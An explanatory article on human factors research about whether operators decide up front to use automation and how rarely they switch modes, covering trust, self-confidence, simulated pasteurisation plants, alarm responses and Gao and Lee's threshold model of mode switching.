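# When people decide to automate a task, and how hard that decision is to change

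## What it means to decide before a task begins

An operator starting a shift at a pumping station may be able to let a controller set the motor's speed from the level in the tank, or set the speed by hand. The operator has to choose before seeing how either will go that day, and can usually switch later. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have given volunteers choices like this since at least the early 1990s, in simulated plants, aircraft and warehouses. Some report that people choose only once. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews work in which people could choose how much of a task to automate, and concludes that they tend to choose one level and stay with it.

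It is harder than it sounds to establish whether people decide this early and whether doing so harms them, partly because authors use the same terms differently. The terms therefore need defining first.

An operator is the person responsible for a task that a machine can do in whole or in part. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". The pump controller does a little of each. Patton calls automation discretionary if the operator can turn it on or off at will. Automation is adaptable if it has several levels and the operator picks the level. For example, the controller might only advise, act once the operator agrees, or act alone. Adaptive automation changes its own level by a set rule, such as taking over whenever the water reaches a certain height near the top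 of the tank. Adaptive systems leave the operator little to decide, so the evidence on early choice comes mostly from discretionary and adaptable automation.

Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation, and experimenters often measure it as the share of time that the operator spends in automatic control. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (here the controller) will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. An operator may trust the controller and still run the pump manually, because they are more confident in their own control or have no time to set the controller up. Patton, who calls the behaviour "dependence", gathered the experiments that had measured both trust and use and found an average correlation of 0.13, so differences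 in trust account for less than 2 per cent of the differences in use. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor way to tell who used the automation, and it doesn't show when they turned it on.

Situation awareness is how well the operator perceives what is happening in the task, understands it and anticipates what comes next. It affects the choice because operators need to notice that a controller is failing before they can sensibly take the pump back from it. People who have spent hours watching automation may notice late or take over badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

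### Three claims and the data they need

An up-front decision is a choice between automatic and manual control that the operator makes before the task or in its first moments. Writers who say that people "decide up front" may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Early choice: the operator chooses at or before the start.
2. Rare switching: having chosen, the operator seldom changes over.
3. Missed switching: the operator fails to change over when doing so would pay.

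One person can illustrate all of these claims. Suppose an operator turns the controller on at six in the morning. At ten, the float that measures the tank level begins to stick, which makes the controller run the pump too hard. The operator leaves it on until the shift ends at two. But some of the claims can be true without the others. A colleague might try both modes for forty minutes, settle on manual control and never touch the controller again. That colleague rarely switches but didn't decide up front. Another might choose at six, keep to that choice all day, and be right throughout because the float never sticks.

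To show that an operator decided early, an experimenter needs a time-stamped record of the operator's first choice and the time when the choice became available. Even then, the record shows only the latest time at which the operator could have decided. If the log shows that the operator switched the controller on at 6.01, they may have decided to do so during the drive to work, or years before.

To show that operators rarely switch between manual and automatic control, a study has to count their switches over a known period when they were free to switch. The usual measure of reliance, the share of time spent in automatic control, does not provide that count. An operator who spends half of an eight-hour shift in automatic control may have switched once or every five minutes.

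Missed switching is the hardest of these claims to establish and the one that matters most in practice. Something must change during the task that makes the other mode better, and the operator must have some way to find this out. The experimenter must also estimate how much the operator would have gained by switching, after subtracting any loss from the switch itself. Never switching is not a mistake if the first choice was sound and conditions stayed the same.

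Much of the research on delegation, the handing of work to another person or a machine, records none of these things. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) argues that many studies ask people which tasks they would hand over, often in hypothetical scenarios, and that their answers may not match what they do during live work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants worked through seven video items with an AI system and said how much they meant to delegate. The odds of their choosing a stronger degree of delegation rose by about a fifth with each successive item (odds ratio 1.22, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), while their trust showed no matching trend. This seems to count against the idea that people fix their policy at the outset, but participants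 could change their minds without consequence because their choices had no effect on the next item. The paper treats the trend as exploratory, since learning, growing comfort and fatigue would each produce it.

### Good reasons for staying put

A person who stays in one mode for a whole session may be resisting change, but there are at least three other explanations. An experimenter has to rule these out before describing the persistence as resistance.

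The simplest explanation for an operator keeping the first choice is that it is still right. If the controller does the job better than the operator throughout a shift from six until two, an operator who would switch as soon as it helped and one who would never switch will leave identical logs.

The drawbacks of switching may also outweigh the benefits. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) gives the best worked example. In 30-minute sessions, crews flew a simulated scout helicopter in search of cargo and enemy craft, and also typed commands to four friendly helicopters. The scout had an autopilot. The experimenters expected that a person working alone would turn it on before typing and take the controls back afterwards, because a skilled pilot could fly faster and on less fuel by hand but could not fly and type at once. None of the five people who worked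 alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes a good deal, but were no more likely to be on autopilot when typing than when not.

That looks like obstinacy until one considers the times involved. Setting a waypoint and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most of the typing sessions it was supposed to cover lasted only 5 to 15. A rough sum with Kirlik's figures shows the problem. Let S be the seconds needed to engage the autopilot and E the seconds of typing, and suppose that the helicopter stands still whenever nobody is flying it (in the simulation it coasted to a stop). The autopilot's top speed was 75 per cent of the manual maximum. A pilot who engages it first spends S seconds going nowhere and then E seconds at three-quarters speed, and covers a distance of 0.75E, counting in seconds of full-speed flight.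 A pilot who simply types first, and then spends the S seconds saved flying by hand at full speed, covers a distance of S. Engaging the autopilot pays only if

0.75E > S.

If S is 5 seconds, the typing has to last longer than about 7 seconds for the autopilot to be worth using. If S is 10, it has to last longer than about 13, which is close to the length of the longest typing sessions. The calculation assumes that pilots could hold full speed by hand, so it understates the autopilot's benefit for those who couldn't. It also leaves out two disadvantages of the autopilot. The autopilot burned more fuel, and some of the commands were emergencies, where a few seconds' delay raised the chance of losing a friendly helicopter for the rest of the session.

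Kirlik's more thorough analysis treated the task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a system that moves by chance between states while someone chooses an action in each. It had four states (autopilot or manual control, with or without typing to do) and two actions (select autopilot, select manual), and Kirlik calculated which choices gave the best results over the long run. The answer depended on how long the autopilot took to engage and disengage, how well it flew compared with the pilot, how often typing came up, how long it lasted and how heavily delay was penalized. If typing comes up often enough, for example, the best policy can be to leave the autopilot on throughout, which avoids having to engage it repeatedly. Kirlik concluded that many of the participants may have been right not to use the autopilot as its designers intended. The conclusion is properly tentative,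 because there were five participants and the explanation came after the surprising result. The later journal version, Kirlik (1993), presents the method as a way to predict how a well-adapted operator will use a given aid. A claim that operators failed to switch when they should have should be based on comparing their behavior with that prediction.

The remaining explanation is that the experiment does not allow switching. In Patton's first experiment, undergraduates matched package codes on one half of a screen and dispatched trucks on the other, with an optional aid that flagged when a truck was full. After trying the task with and without the aid, they chose whether to have it for the next block of work and could not change that choice until the block ended. The experiment therefore cleanly records a decision made before a task begins, which few studies do. But it provides no evidence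 about whether people would have stayed with that decision. A reader who saw only the usage figures might think it did, because every participant's usage was either 0 or 100 per cent for the block.

### Misuse and disuse

When none of these explanations fits, and the operator would have done better in the other mode, the error is usually called misuse or disuse, terms that come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little, commonly because its alarms have gone off falsely too often. Lee and See give as an example of misuse the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have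 helped them. Neither term depends on when the operator decided, so both can apply to someone who switches modes often during a task but at the wrong times.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, trace the two errors to three causes. Operators may not recognise that they have an alternative, may misjudge how well one of the options would serve them, or may knowingly take the worse one. At the pumping station, an operator might forget that the hand setting exists, think the controller is working well when it isn't, or see that it isn't and leave it on anyway. The log would look the same in all three cases, so an experimenter who wants to know why someone failed to switch has to ask, or vary what the operator knows and see whether the behaviour changes.

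### Starting modes and short trials

Two features of an experiment's design can produce something very like an up-front decision, or hide one.

A default is the mode a system is in unless someone changes it. People tend to leave defaults alone. A British study of shopping websites, *Research into potentially harmful online choice architecture*, found that consumers strongly tend to keep a preselected option, although it did not find that the defaults in use led them to make incorrect decisions. Shopping differs from operating an automated system, which can develop a fault during a task, but both present the same measurement problem, because the record is identical whether a person chose the default or did nothing.

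When a task starts in automatic mode, an early decision to use automation is harder to detect than an early decision against it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, analyse data from a simulated pasteurisation plant in which every trial began in automatic mode and operators could switch at any time. Within a trial, operators usually spent either all or none of the time in automatic control. Those who spent none must have turned the automation off almost at once, which is good evidence of an early choice. Those who spent all of it there may have chosen just as early, been waiting to see, or never considered the question. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by starting half of the participants in each mode, or by requiring a yes or no before the work begins, as Patton did.

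The length of a trial also matters because trust changes gradually after a fault appears or disappears. Gao and Lee call this inertia. Present trust depends on earlier trust, so both trust and reliance lag behind changes in the system. If the lag is longer than the time left in the trial, someone who was slowly coming round to manual control will be recorded as never having switched. Short trials also give people less reason to switch. A change of mode that takes ten seconds of attention and improves performance slightly may be well worth making with seven hours left in a shift, but not with one minute left.

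Each trial at the pasteurisation plant lasted four minutes, and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout, so an operator who judged it correctly at the start had little reason to reconsider during the trial. Across trials, however, faults appeared and grew, and as those in the automatic control got larger, more operators switched to manual. Counting only the switches within trials would suggest that operators hardly ever changed their minds, when they did so between trials, in the direction the faults justified.

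## Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant

The four-minute trials that Gao and Lee analysed came from a simulated pasteurisation plant, one of several versions that researchers have used since the late 1980s to study when people take control from a machine. Raw milk, or orange juice in some versions, flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Liquid that leaves the heater too cool goes back for another pass, and liquid that gets too hot burns and is wasted. The operator tries to process as much liquid as possible within those limits. Running the pump faster raises output but gives the heater less time to warm each litre, and because the plant responds with a lag, a hurried correction can easily overshoot.

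Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, let operators set the pump's rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and gave them pumps of varying quality. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant at the University of Tsukuba and repeated the procedure with twelve male students. In this version, milk had to leave the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius. The pump could deliver the requested rate, 10 per cent too much, or a rate that strayed at random. The display of the pump's rate could likewise be accurate, 10 per cent too high, or random. The three pump behaviours and three displays were combined to make nine plants. Each student ran each plant four times and rated their trust in the pump after every run.

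### Trust, self-confidence and the previous choice

Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate components. Operators used the controllers they trusted and did the work of the others by hand, and trust and use were highly correlated.

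Patton's average correlation between trust and use across experiments, by contrast, was only 0.13. This may be because Muir and Moray's operators worked with better and worse automation in turn, so each operator's trust and use could rise and fall together. When everyone has the same aid, the correlation depends on differences between people, who may rate trust by different standards.

The replication also found a weaker link than the original, a correlation of 0.31, and its results show one way this can happen. Three of the twelve students let the plant crash, and Jieun Lee dropped their data. Of the remaining nine, three ran the pump only by hand and three only automatically, so their use of the controller stayed the same over the 36 runs, whether or not their trust changed. The nine students spent an average of 63.9 per cent of their time in automatic control, a figure that could also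 have come from a group who all switched back and forth. Since six of them never switched, the other three must have averaged about 92 per cent.

Six people kept to one mode through nine different plants, a striking example of how rarely people switch. It is less clear that they missed a chance to do better. On average, students successfully pasteurised between 88% and 96% of the milk in each of the nine plants, so most may have had little to gain from switching. The three who crashed the plant had the most to gain, so they would have been the most interesting to examine.

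The thesis is less helpful on early choices. It reports that eight of the twelve students selected automatic control from the start of training to the end of the experiment, but they cannot all have used only automatic control, because only three of the nine did. It also doesn't contain a reliable count of switches. It gives averages of 30.13 changes of mode in Muir and Moray's experiment and 26.8 in the replication, but the second figure matches the average number of manual adjustments to the pump in the thesis's own results, so it is probably a count of those.

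In the original experiment, operators spent only 11.67 per cent of their time in automatic control. Jieun Lee suggests that people had grown used to automation in the intervening three decades, and that the students found manual control hard and doubted they could do it well.

That second explanation brings in self-confidence, which John Lee had measured alongside trust in his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Lee is also the co-author of Gao and Lee, and he published journal papers on the plant with Neville Moray in 1992 and 1994. The dissertation describes four experiments. In the first, a fault affected trust gradually, over several trials. Trust also recovered slowly, and Gao and Lee note that trust in a pump's controller did not fully return when the controller became more reliable.

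The second experiment showed that the difference between operators' trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in their own skill predicted use better than trust alone. An operator who rates the controller at six out of ten will probably use it if they rate their own skill at four, but will probably work by hand if they rate their skill at eight. Operators' past use of automatic control and their personal bias towards one mode or the other also helped to predict how much they used it. Together, these factors accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. The third experiment produced similar results with different faults.

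These figures are high for research on human behaviour, but past use probably accounts for a good part of them. If an operator changes mode twice in 40 trials, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 37 of the 39 trials after the first, without any information about trust. A model that includes past use will therefore predict well for anyone who seldom switches, whatever their reason. Its accuracy is evidence that use persists, but does not show whether the operator is being stubborn or sensible.

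The personal bias is more directly relevant to operators' early choices. In the third experiment it corresponded to the operator's general attitude to automation, which suggests that people had partly decided whether to use it before they started running the plant. Their use of automation also changed with their trust and self-confidence.

### Manual control to the point of failure

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators changed to manual. When disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few changed to automatic, and the rest carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. This is similar to the missed switching that the example of the sticking float at the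 pumping station illustrates.

Kirlik's helicopter crews had a good reason to ignore their autopilot, which took up to ten seconds to engage. For Lee and Moray's operators, engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as giving a manual command, so the effort of switching cannot explain why they didn't switch. Lee and Moray conclude that the operators were biased towards persisting with manual control.

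I would not read this as a general reluctance to change, since the same operators left automatic control when it failed. The comparison between the two directions of switching is also not quite fair. An automatic controller that cannot work at all leaves the operator no choice, whereas an operator struggling with manual control can still hope that the next adjustment will put things right. An operator in manual control also cannot easily see how the controller would have handled the disturbance. Operators could persist with manual control for any of these reasons without preferring it for its own sake. Still, the plant failed while an alternative was a few keystrokes away, and that is better evidence of missed switching than any usage figure.

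Trust may also make operators more likely to commit the opposite error, staying too long in automatic control, because those who trust a controller most are the least likely to be watching when it goes wrong. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and John Lee found in his fourth experiment that they monitored untrusted automation more.

### Four minutes at a time

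In a thesis on sound in semi-automatic process control, See (2002) tested whether operators would manage faults better if they could hear the plant. In the experiment, as Gao and Lee describe it, twenty-four people ran a plant that pasteurised orange juice, adjusting the heater and the rates of the juice and steam pumps. Some heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the others heard noise unrelated to it.

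The experiment ran for three days, with 38 trials of four minutes each:

| Day | Trials without faults | Trials with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, after training | none |
| 2 | 6 | 10, affecting either automatic or manual control |
| 3 | 6 | 10, affecting the other kind of control |

Faults grew larger over each run of ten trials. Half of the operators faced the automatic faults first, and the rest faced the manual faults first. An operator who wanted to make as much juice as possible therefore had reason to prefer one mode on the second day and the other on the third.

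Operators in these trials spent either nearly all or nearly none of their time in automatic control. Every trial started in that mode, so those who spent almost no time in it must have left it almost at once. Gao and Lee don't report when operators switched modes. I inferred this from the shares of time, which limit how late the first switch could have been.

All the time before the first switch counts as automatic, so the first switch must have come no later than the total time the operator spent in automatic control. An operator who spent 5 per cent of a 240-second trial in automatic control must therefore have first switched within 12 seconds of the start.

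The plant went back to automatic on every trial, so an operator who preferred manual control also had to turn the automation off each time. Someone who ran ten trials by hand had rejected the automation ten times. A 95 per cent share of time in automatic means only that the operator spent 12 seconds in manual control at some point, perhaps near the end.

The operators seem more likely to have brought a judgement with them from the previous trial than to have made up their minds during those first seconds by watching the automation. The plant had time lags built in, so an operator could often have learned little from a few seconds of watching about how the trial would turn out. Some may still have decided that way, especially when a fault was large or the sound revealed it. In either case they chose at or near the start of the trial, so See's data support early choice at the scale of four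 minutes.

The shares are also evidence that operators rarely switched modes within a trial. An operator who changed to manual halfway through would have a share of 50 per cent, and one who changed after a minute would have 25 per cent, but such shares were uncommon. However, the automation's capability stayed constant within each trial, so operators had little to gain from using both modes unless they needed to try each to find out which was better. The all-or-none pattern would be expected if operators had judged the plant correctly, but also if they had judged it wrongly and never checked.

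The operators' behaviour between trials helps to distinguish these explanations. More of See's operators moved to manual control as the faults in the automatic control grew, whereas people unable to revise a first choice would have kept it through all ten faulty trials. They switched between trials, when the plant returned to automatic control and so they faced the choice again.

Operators' trust and reliance both lagged behind changes in the plant, but the shares of time don't show how much juice an operator lost by waiting, so we can't tell whether a particular switch came too late. Trust matched the automation's capability better among operators who heard the informative sound than among those who heard noise, and both their trust and their reliance showed less inertia. Better information about the plant should have made little difference if the lag came only from attachment to an earlier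 choice, so at least some of the delay came from not knowing that anything had changed. Only six people were tested for each combination of sound and fault order, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Choosing manual or automatic control also affected what operators learned. In the group that heard the sound and experienced manual faults first, self-confidence rose a little when the manual faults ended, and rose much more when automatic faults led operators to take over and run the plant by hand. An operator who had stayed in automatic control throughout would not have had that experience. Gao and Lee later built equations that describe how each choice affects an operator's experience, and how that experience affects the next choice.

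See's experiment reset the controller to its starting mode every four minutes, between trials, which prompted operators to choose a mode again. Nobody resets the controller this way during a continuous shift at the pumping station, so an operator who would readily choose again after a reset may never think to do so. The experiment therefore does not show how often people change modes when nothing prompts them.

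### Always or never acting on an alarm

Research on alarms has found a similar pattern, called an extreme response strategy, in which a person acts on nearly every alarm or on nearly none. The alternative researchers usually describe is probability matching, in which a person who expects 70 per cent of alarms to be true acts on about 70 per cent of them.

Probability matching sounds reasonable, and it is a poor strategy for someone who cannot check the alarms. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true and r the share of alarms that the person acts on. Without a way to tell true alarms from false ones, the person is right when they act on a true alarm or ignore a false one, and the expected share of correct decisions is

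rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + r(2p − 1).

The share of correct decisions rises steadily with r if p is above one half, and falls steadily if p is below it. It is therefore best to act on every alarm in the first case and on none in the second. With p at 0.7, matching gives 58 per cent correct decisions and acting on every alarm gives 70. The calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is plainly wrong for a smoke detector, where ignoring a real fire is far worse than going outside for nothing. Weighting the mistakes differently changes the point at which acting on every alarm becomes better than acting on none, but it doesn't make a mixture better. In the juice plant too, if one option is better throughout, using it every time is better than mixing the two.

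People vary a good deal in whether they behave this way. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 10 per cent of the students treated all or nearly all alarms the same way, and about 90 per cent responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that extreme responding was far more common among 56 students who monitored a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. The students could not check the alarms, and they gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. By the second block of 100 decisions, 35 of the 56 treated at least nine alarms in ten the same way.

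Some of that difference comes from how often the alarms were true. In two of the five groups the rate was 10 or 90 per cent, and at those rates a person who matched the probabilities perfectly would be hard to tell from one who responded in the extreme. It also matters whether people can check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss in which extreme responding ranged from 0 to 12 per cent when people could check, and reached 52 per cent when they could not.

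Their own first experiment also shows how an average can mislead. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, the mean response rate followed the probability of a true alarm closely enough to look like matching. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten and three acted on nearly all of them. The other 16 fell in between, so fewer than half of the students could have been matching.

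Responding to alarms differs from running the pasteurisation plant in how often a person must decide. Each alarm requires a new decision, so a person who treats a hundred alarms alike has applied the same policy a hundred times. The plant stays in its current mode until somebody changes it, so a whole trial in one mode may reflect a single decision, or none if the mode was automatic.

An extreme strategy can also begin later. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang followed 41 students through 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, while an aid warned them when it detected a person in a set of four photographs. To look at the photographs themselves, they had to leave the tracking display. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time when it gave a warning and 84 per cent of the time when it gave no warning, but the students had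 to discover this for themselves.

Schuler and Yang counted the students who followed the aid without checking more than 90 per cent of the time:

| Trials | Followed the warnings | Followed the silences |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 4 | 8 |
| 26–50 | 8 | 10 |
| 51–75 | 15 | 15 |
| 76–100 | 16 | 20 |

Over the same period the average tracking score rose from 156 to 202, while the detection score hardly changed, falling from 102 to 99. Practice with the joystick must account for some of the improvement, but the students were also spending more time on tracking and seem to have lost little by it. Many of them checked at first and stopped once they had seen how the aid performed. Like the colleague at the pumping station who tried both modes for forty minutes before settling on one, they adopted their policy only after some experience, and by the end they rarely departed from it.

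## A model of why the first choice persists

When an operator ran the pasteurisation plant in one mode for a whole trial and returned to the same mode in the next, that choice depended partly on what had happened earlier. Gao and Lee expressed this dependence in equations. Their model updates in many steps, each time calculating how capable the operator believes each mode to be, how far trust in the automation exceeds self-confidence, and whether the gap is wide enough to make the operator switch modes.

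They started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 to describe how somebody deliberates over a single choice. In that theory a person's attention wanders between the things that might happen, and each thought pushes preference a little towards one option. Gao and Lee illustrate it with an operator who has two faults in mind. If the automatic controller fails, relying on it loses 500 points and working by hand earns 200. If the fault affects manual control instead, relying on the controller earns 500 and working by hand loses 200. Let w be the average share of attention that goes to a failure of the controller. If the operator takes the points at face value, the average advantage of automatic control is

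−500w + 500(1 − w) − [200w − 200(1 − w)] = 700(1 − 2w).

An operator who gives 40 per cent of their attention to the controller's faults therefore drifts towards automatic control by an average of 140 points a step, with random variation. The operator decides once the running total passes a threshold.

The original theory describes deliberation only up to the decision. A pumping station operator keeps working afterward, and what they see next depends on which mode they picked. Gao and Lee therefore made two changes. In their version, preference settles at the difference between the two modes instead of growing for as long as deliberation lasts, and each decision affects the information that goes into the next one.

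### From belief to a change of mode

Write CA for the true capability of the automation and CM for that of the operator working by hand. The operator knows neither, and holds a belief B about each. While the operator can observe a mode, the belief about it moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)] / b₁.

The number b₁ describes the transparency of the interface. At b₁ = 1, the operator's belief about capability matches the true capability after one step, while at b₁ = 10 each step closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

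Trust T then follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence SC follows the belief about manual control, in the same way:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + sB(n) + noise.

Preference P is T minus SC. With a perfectly transparent interface, and ignoring the one-step delay in belief, all of this reduces to

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + s(CA − CM) + noise.

The parameter s sets the inertia of the operator's preference. If s is 1, the earlier preference has no effect on the new one. If s is 0.5, half of each new preference carries over from the previous step, and if s is 0, the preference stays the same whatever happens in the plant. The starting value, P(0), is called z and represents any bias the operator brings to the task from temperament, earlier jobs or what other people have said about the system.

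In the model, operators stick to a mode because of the threshold θ. An operator in automatic control changes to manual only when P falls below −θ, and an operator in manual changes to automatic only when P rises above θ. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode.

Suppose θ is 0.27 and the pump operator's own capability is 0.6. Leaving noise aside, preference settles at CA − 0.6, which is inside the band whenever the controller's capability is between 0.33 and 0.87. In that range, two operators with the same skill, the same controller and the same opinion of both could run the pump differently all day, only because one started in automatic and the other in manual. A household thermostat has a similar band, which keeps the boiler from switching on and off at every small change in temperature.

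In the model, a wide band makes all switches rare, including the ones that would have helped. Early choice enters only through z and the mode in which the task begins.

### How well it fits

Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials in See's experiment and compared the results with the shares of time that the real operators had spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79 per cent of the variance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. They then altered one parameter at a time for the group that heard the informative sound and met the manual faults first:

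| Setting | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| As fitted (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27, z = 0.3) | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Preference never learns (s = 0) | 38% |
| Preference has no memory (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly transparent interface (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Very opaque interface (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No initial bias (z = 0) | 77% |
| Strong bias towards manual (z = −0.8) | 75% |
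| Strong bias towards automatic (z = 0.8) | 29% |

Without a threshold, the simulated operators switch modes continually within a trial, which the real operators did not do. A threshold of 0.7 makes the first decision permanent and fits the data even worse, which is direct evidence against the strong claim that people decide once and for all. See's operators stayed in their current mode when the difference between modes was small and switched when it was large.

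The evidence for inertia in trust is much weaker. Removing the memory in trust and self-confidence lowers the fit by only two percentage points. That version still has some lag, because belief takes time to catch up with changes in the plant, but making belief catch up at once while keeping the memory doesn't worsen the fit either. Gao and Lee do not give a figure for a version with neither lag. A delay somewhere between the plant and the decision is plausible, but these results don't show where it occurs.

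A moderate initial bias also makes little difference. Setting z to zero loses two points, so we can learn little from these trials about whether operators were already leaning toward one choice when they arrived.

The good figures also call for some caution, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for those that fitted these same data, from six people in each condition. They say that a close fit is not a sufficient test. The model does somewhat better at matching how the operators' ratings changed over the trials, which it could easily have got wrong. In the group with sound and manual faults first, the model's values correlated with the operators' ratings at 0.90 for trust and 0.86 for self-confidence. In the group with noise and manual faults first, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47, largely because one person's confidence collapsed when the faults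 began.

### A failure and a half-failure

The effect of the threshold is easiest to follow without noise. In this example, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and z = 0.3, and the operator's manual capability stays at 0.6. The controller's capability starts at 0.9, so the operator's initial preference of 0.3 is correct.

Now the controller fails completely, and CA drops to 0. The difference between the modes is −0.6, and preference moves as follows:

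P(1) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.15
P(2) = 0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.375

The second value is below −0.27, so the operator takes over at the second step.

If the controller only deteriorates to 0.4, the difference is −0.2. Preference falls from 0.3 to 0.05, then to −0.075, −0.138 and −0.169, and approaches −0.2 without ever reaching −0.27. The operator therefore stays in automatic control permanently, although manual control would be better by 0.2 at every step. More time would not help, because the operator's trust and self-confidence have already adjusted to the new conditions. At the pumping station, a float that sticks might do more harm over a shift than one that jams completely, because the operator would take over only after the jam.

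The interface decides how long the complete failure goes unanswered. With everything else as before, the operator takes over at these steps:

| Transparency | Step at which the operator takes over |
|---|---|
| b₁ = 1, perfect | 2 |
| b₁ = 2, the value fitted to operators who heard the plant | 3 |
| b₁ = 10, the value fitted to operators who heard noise | 11 |
| b₁ = 100, almost opaque | 101 |

With noise added, the operator facing the half-failure would eventually leave automatic control. Gao and Lee give 0.1 as the variance of the noise in trust and in self-confidence, but their thresholds of 0.27 and 0.7 follow from their formulas only if 0.1 is the standard deviation. On that reading, preference fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.16. An operator whose preference averages −0.2 would then usually fall below −0.27 within five or six steps of the deterioration.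 At the fitted values, the threshold delays small corrections and leaves their timing to chance. It would have to be much wider relative to the noise to block them permanently.

### Losing sight of the other mode

Another mechanism in the model can keep an operator in the same mode much longer. It depends on whether the operator can see how a mode is performing when they aren't using it.

Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller's radar with the automatic sorter on a photocopier. The air traffic controller can see the radar's output even when choosing not to act on it, but people can tell how well the sorter is working only by using it. A pump controller might keep displaying the speed it would have set while the operator works by hand, like the radar, or it might be off, like the sorter.

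When a mode is hidden, the operator's belief about it has nothing new to go on. The model assumes that it drifts back towards the operator's first impression, B(0):

B(n) = B(n − 1) + [B(0) − B(n − 1)] / b₀.

A large b₀ means a slow drift. For example, the operator has taken over from the controller that failed completely, and preference has settled at −0.6. A technician then repairs the controller, and its capability returns to 0.9.

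If the operator can see the controller's performance, preference moves toward 0.3, covering half the remaining distance at each step: −0.15, 0.075, 0.188, 0.244, 0.272. The last value is above 0.27, so the operator returns to automatic control at the fifth step.

If the controller is hidden, the operator's belief about it was 0 when they took over, and it can only drift back to the first impression. With b₀ = 50 and a first impression of 0.9, a fiftieth of the gap closes at each step, so after k steps the belief is 0.9(1 − 0.98ᵏ). Preference follows slightly behind. Once the first few steps are past it is very nearly

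P(k) = 0.3 − 0.919 × 0.98ᵏ.

It passes 0.27 at step 170, when 0.98ᵏ falls below 0.0327. With noise, both returns would happen sooner, after roughly four and sixty steps, but the difference between them would still be large.

The operator learns nothing about the repair during the 170 steps, and would go back to the controller at the same step if it had never been repaired. An operator whose first impression was 0.85 instead of 0.9 would never go back, because their preference would settle at 0.25, inside the band. Below a first impression of 0.87, no improvement in the controller changes what the operator does.

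The figure of 170 also depends on the value of b₀, which the data hardly constrain. Gao and Lee tried values of 1, 50 and ten billion. Setting b₀ to 50 improved the fit by 5 per cent in one condition and not at all in the other three. The operator would return in about five steps if b₀ were 1, and in practice never if it were ten billion. Data from See's plant could not settle the value, because every trial began in automatic control and so let everyone observe the automation again.

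Despite this uncertainty, too high an opinion of the controller is more likely to be corrected than too low an opinion. An operator who overrates the controller will use it, see it perform badly and revise their opinion, while one who underrates it will work by hand and so see nothing that could change their mind.

Gao and Lee found the reverse in their simulations. In See's plant, operators could not tell how well they would do by hand without trying. Simulated operators who began with a very low opinion of their own skill kept to automatic control and had little chance to find out that they were wrong. An equally low opinion of the automation did almost no harm, because they saw it working anyway. The real operators did not behave like the simulated ones who doubted their own skill, so a strong bias towards automatic control reduced the model's fit to 29 per cent.

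Visibility may also explain why experiments disagree. In two other studies, people went back to the automation as soon as it had recovered, but trust in the plant's pump controller recovered only in part. Gao and Lee suggest the results differ because the pump controller was hidden from people working by hand, while the automation in the other studies stayed in view. This remains a hypothesis because it rests on simulations of the two kinds of automation.

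### Other reasons for a threshold

Gao and Lee interpret θ as a measure of deliberation. The more important or risky the decision, the larger the difference a person wants to see before acting on it. But the equations only require preference to pass a certain value before the operator switches, and several things other than deliberation would have the same effect.

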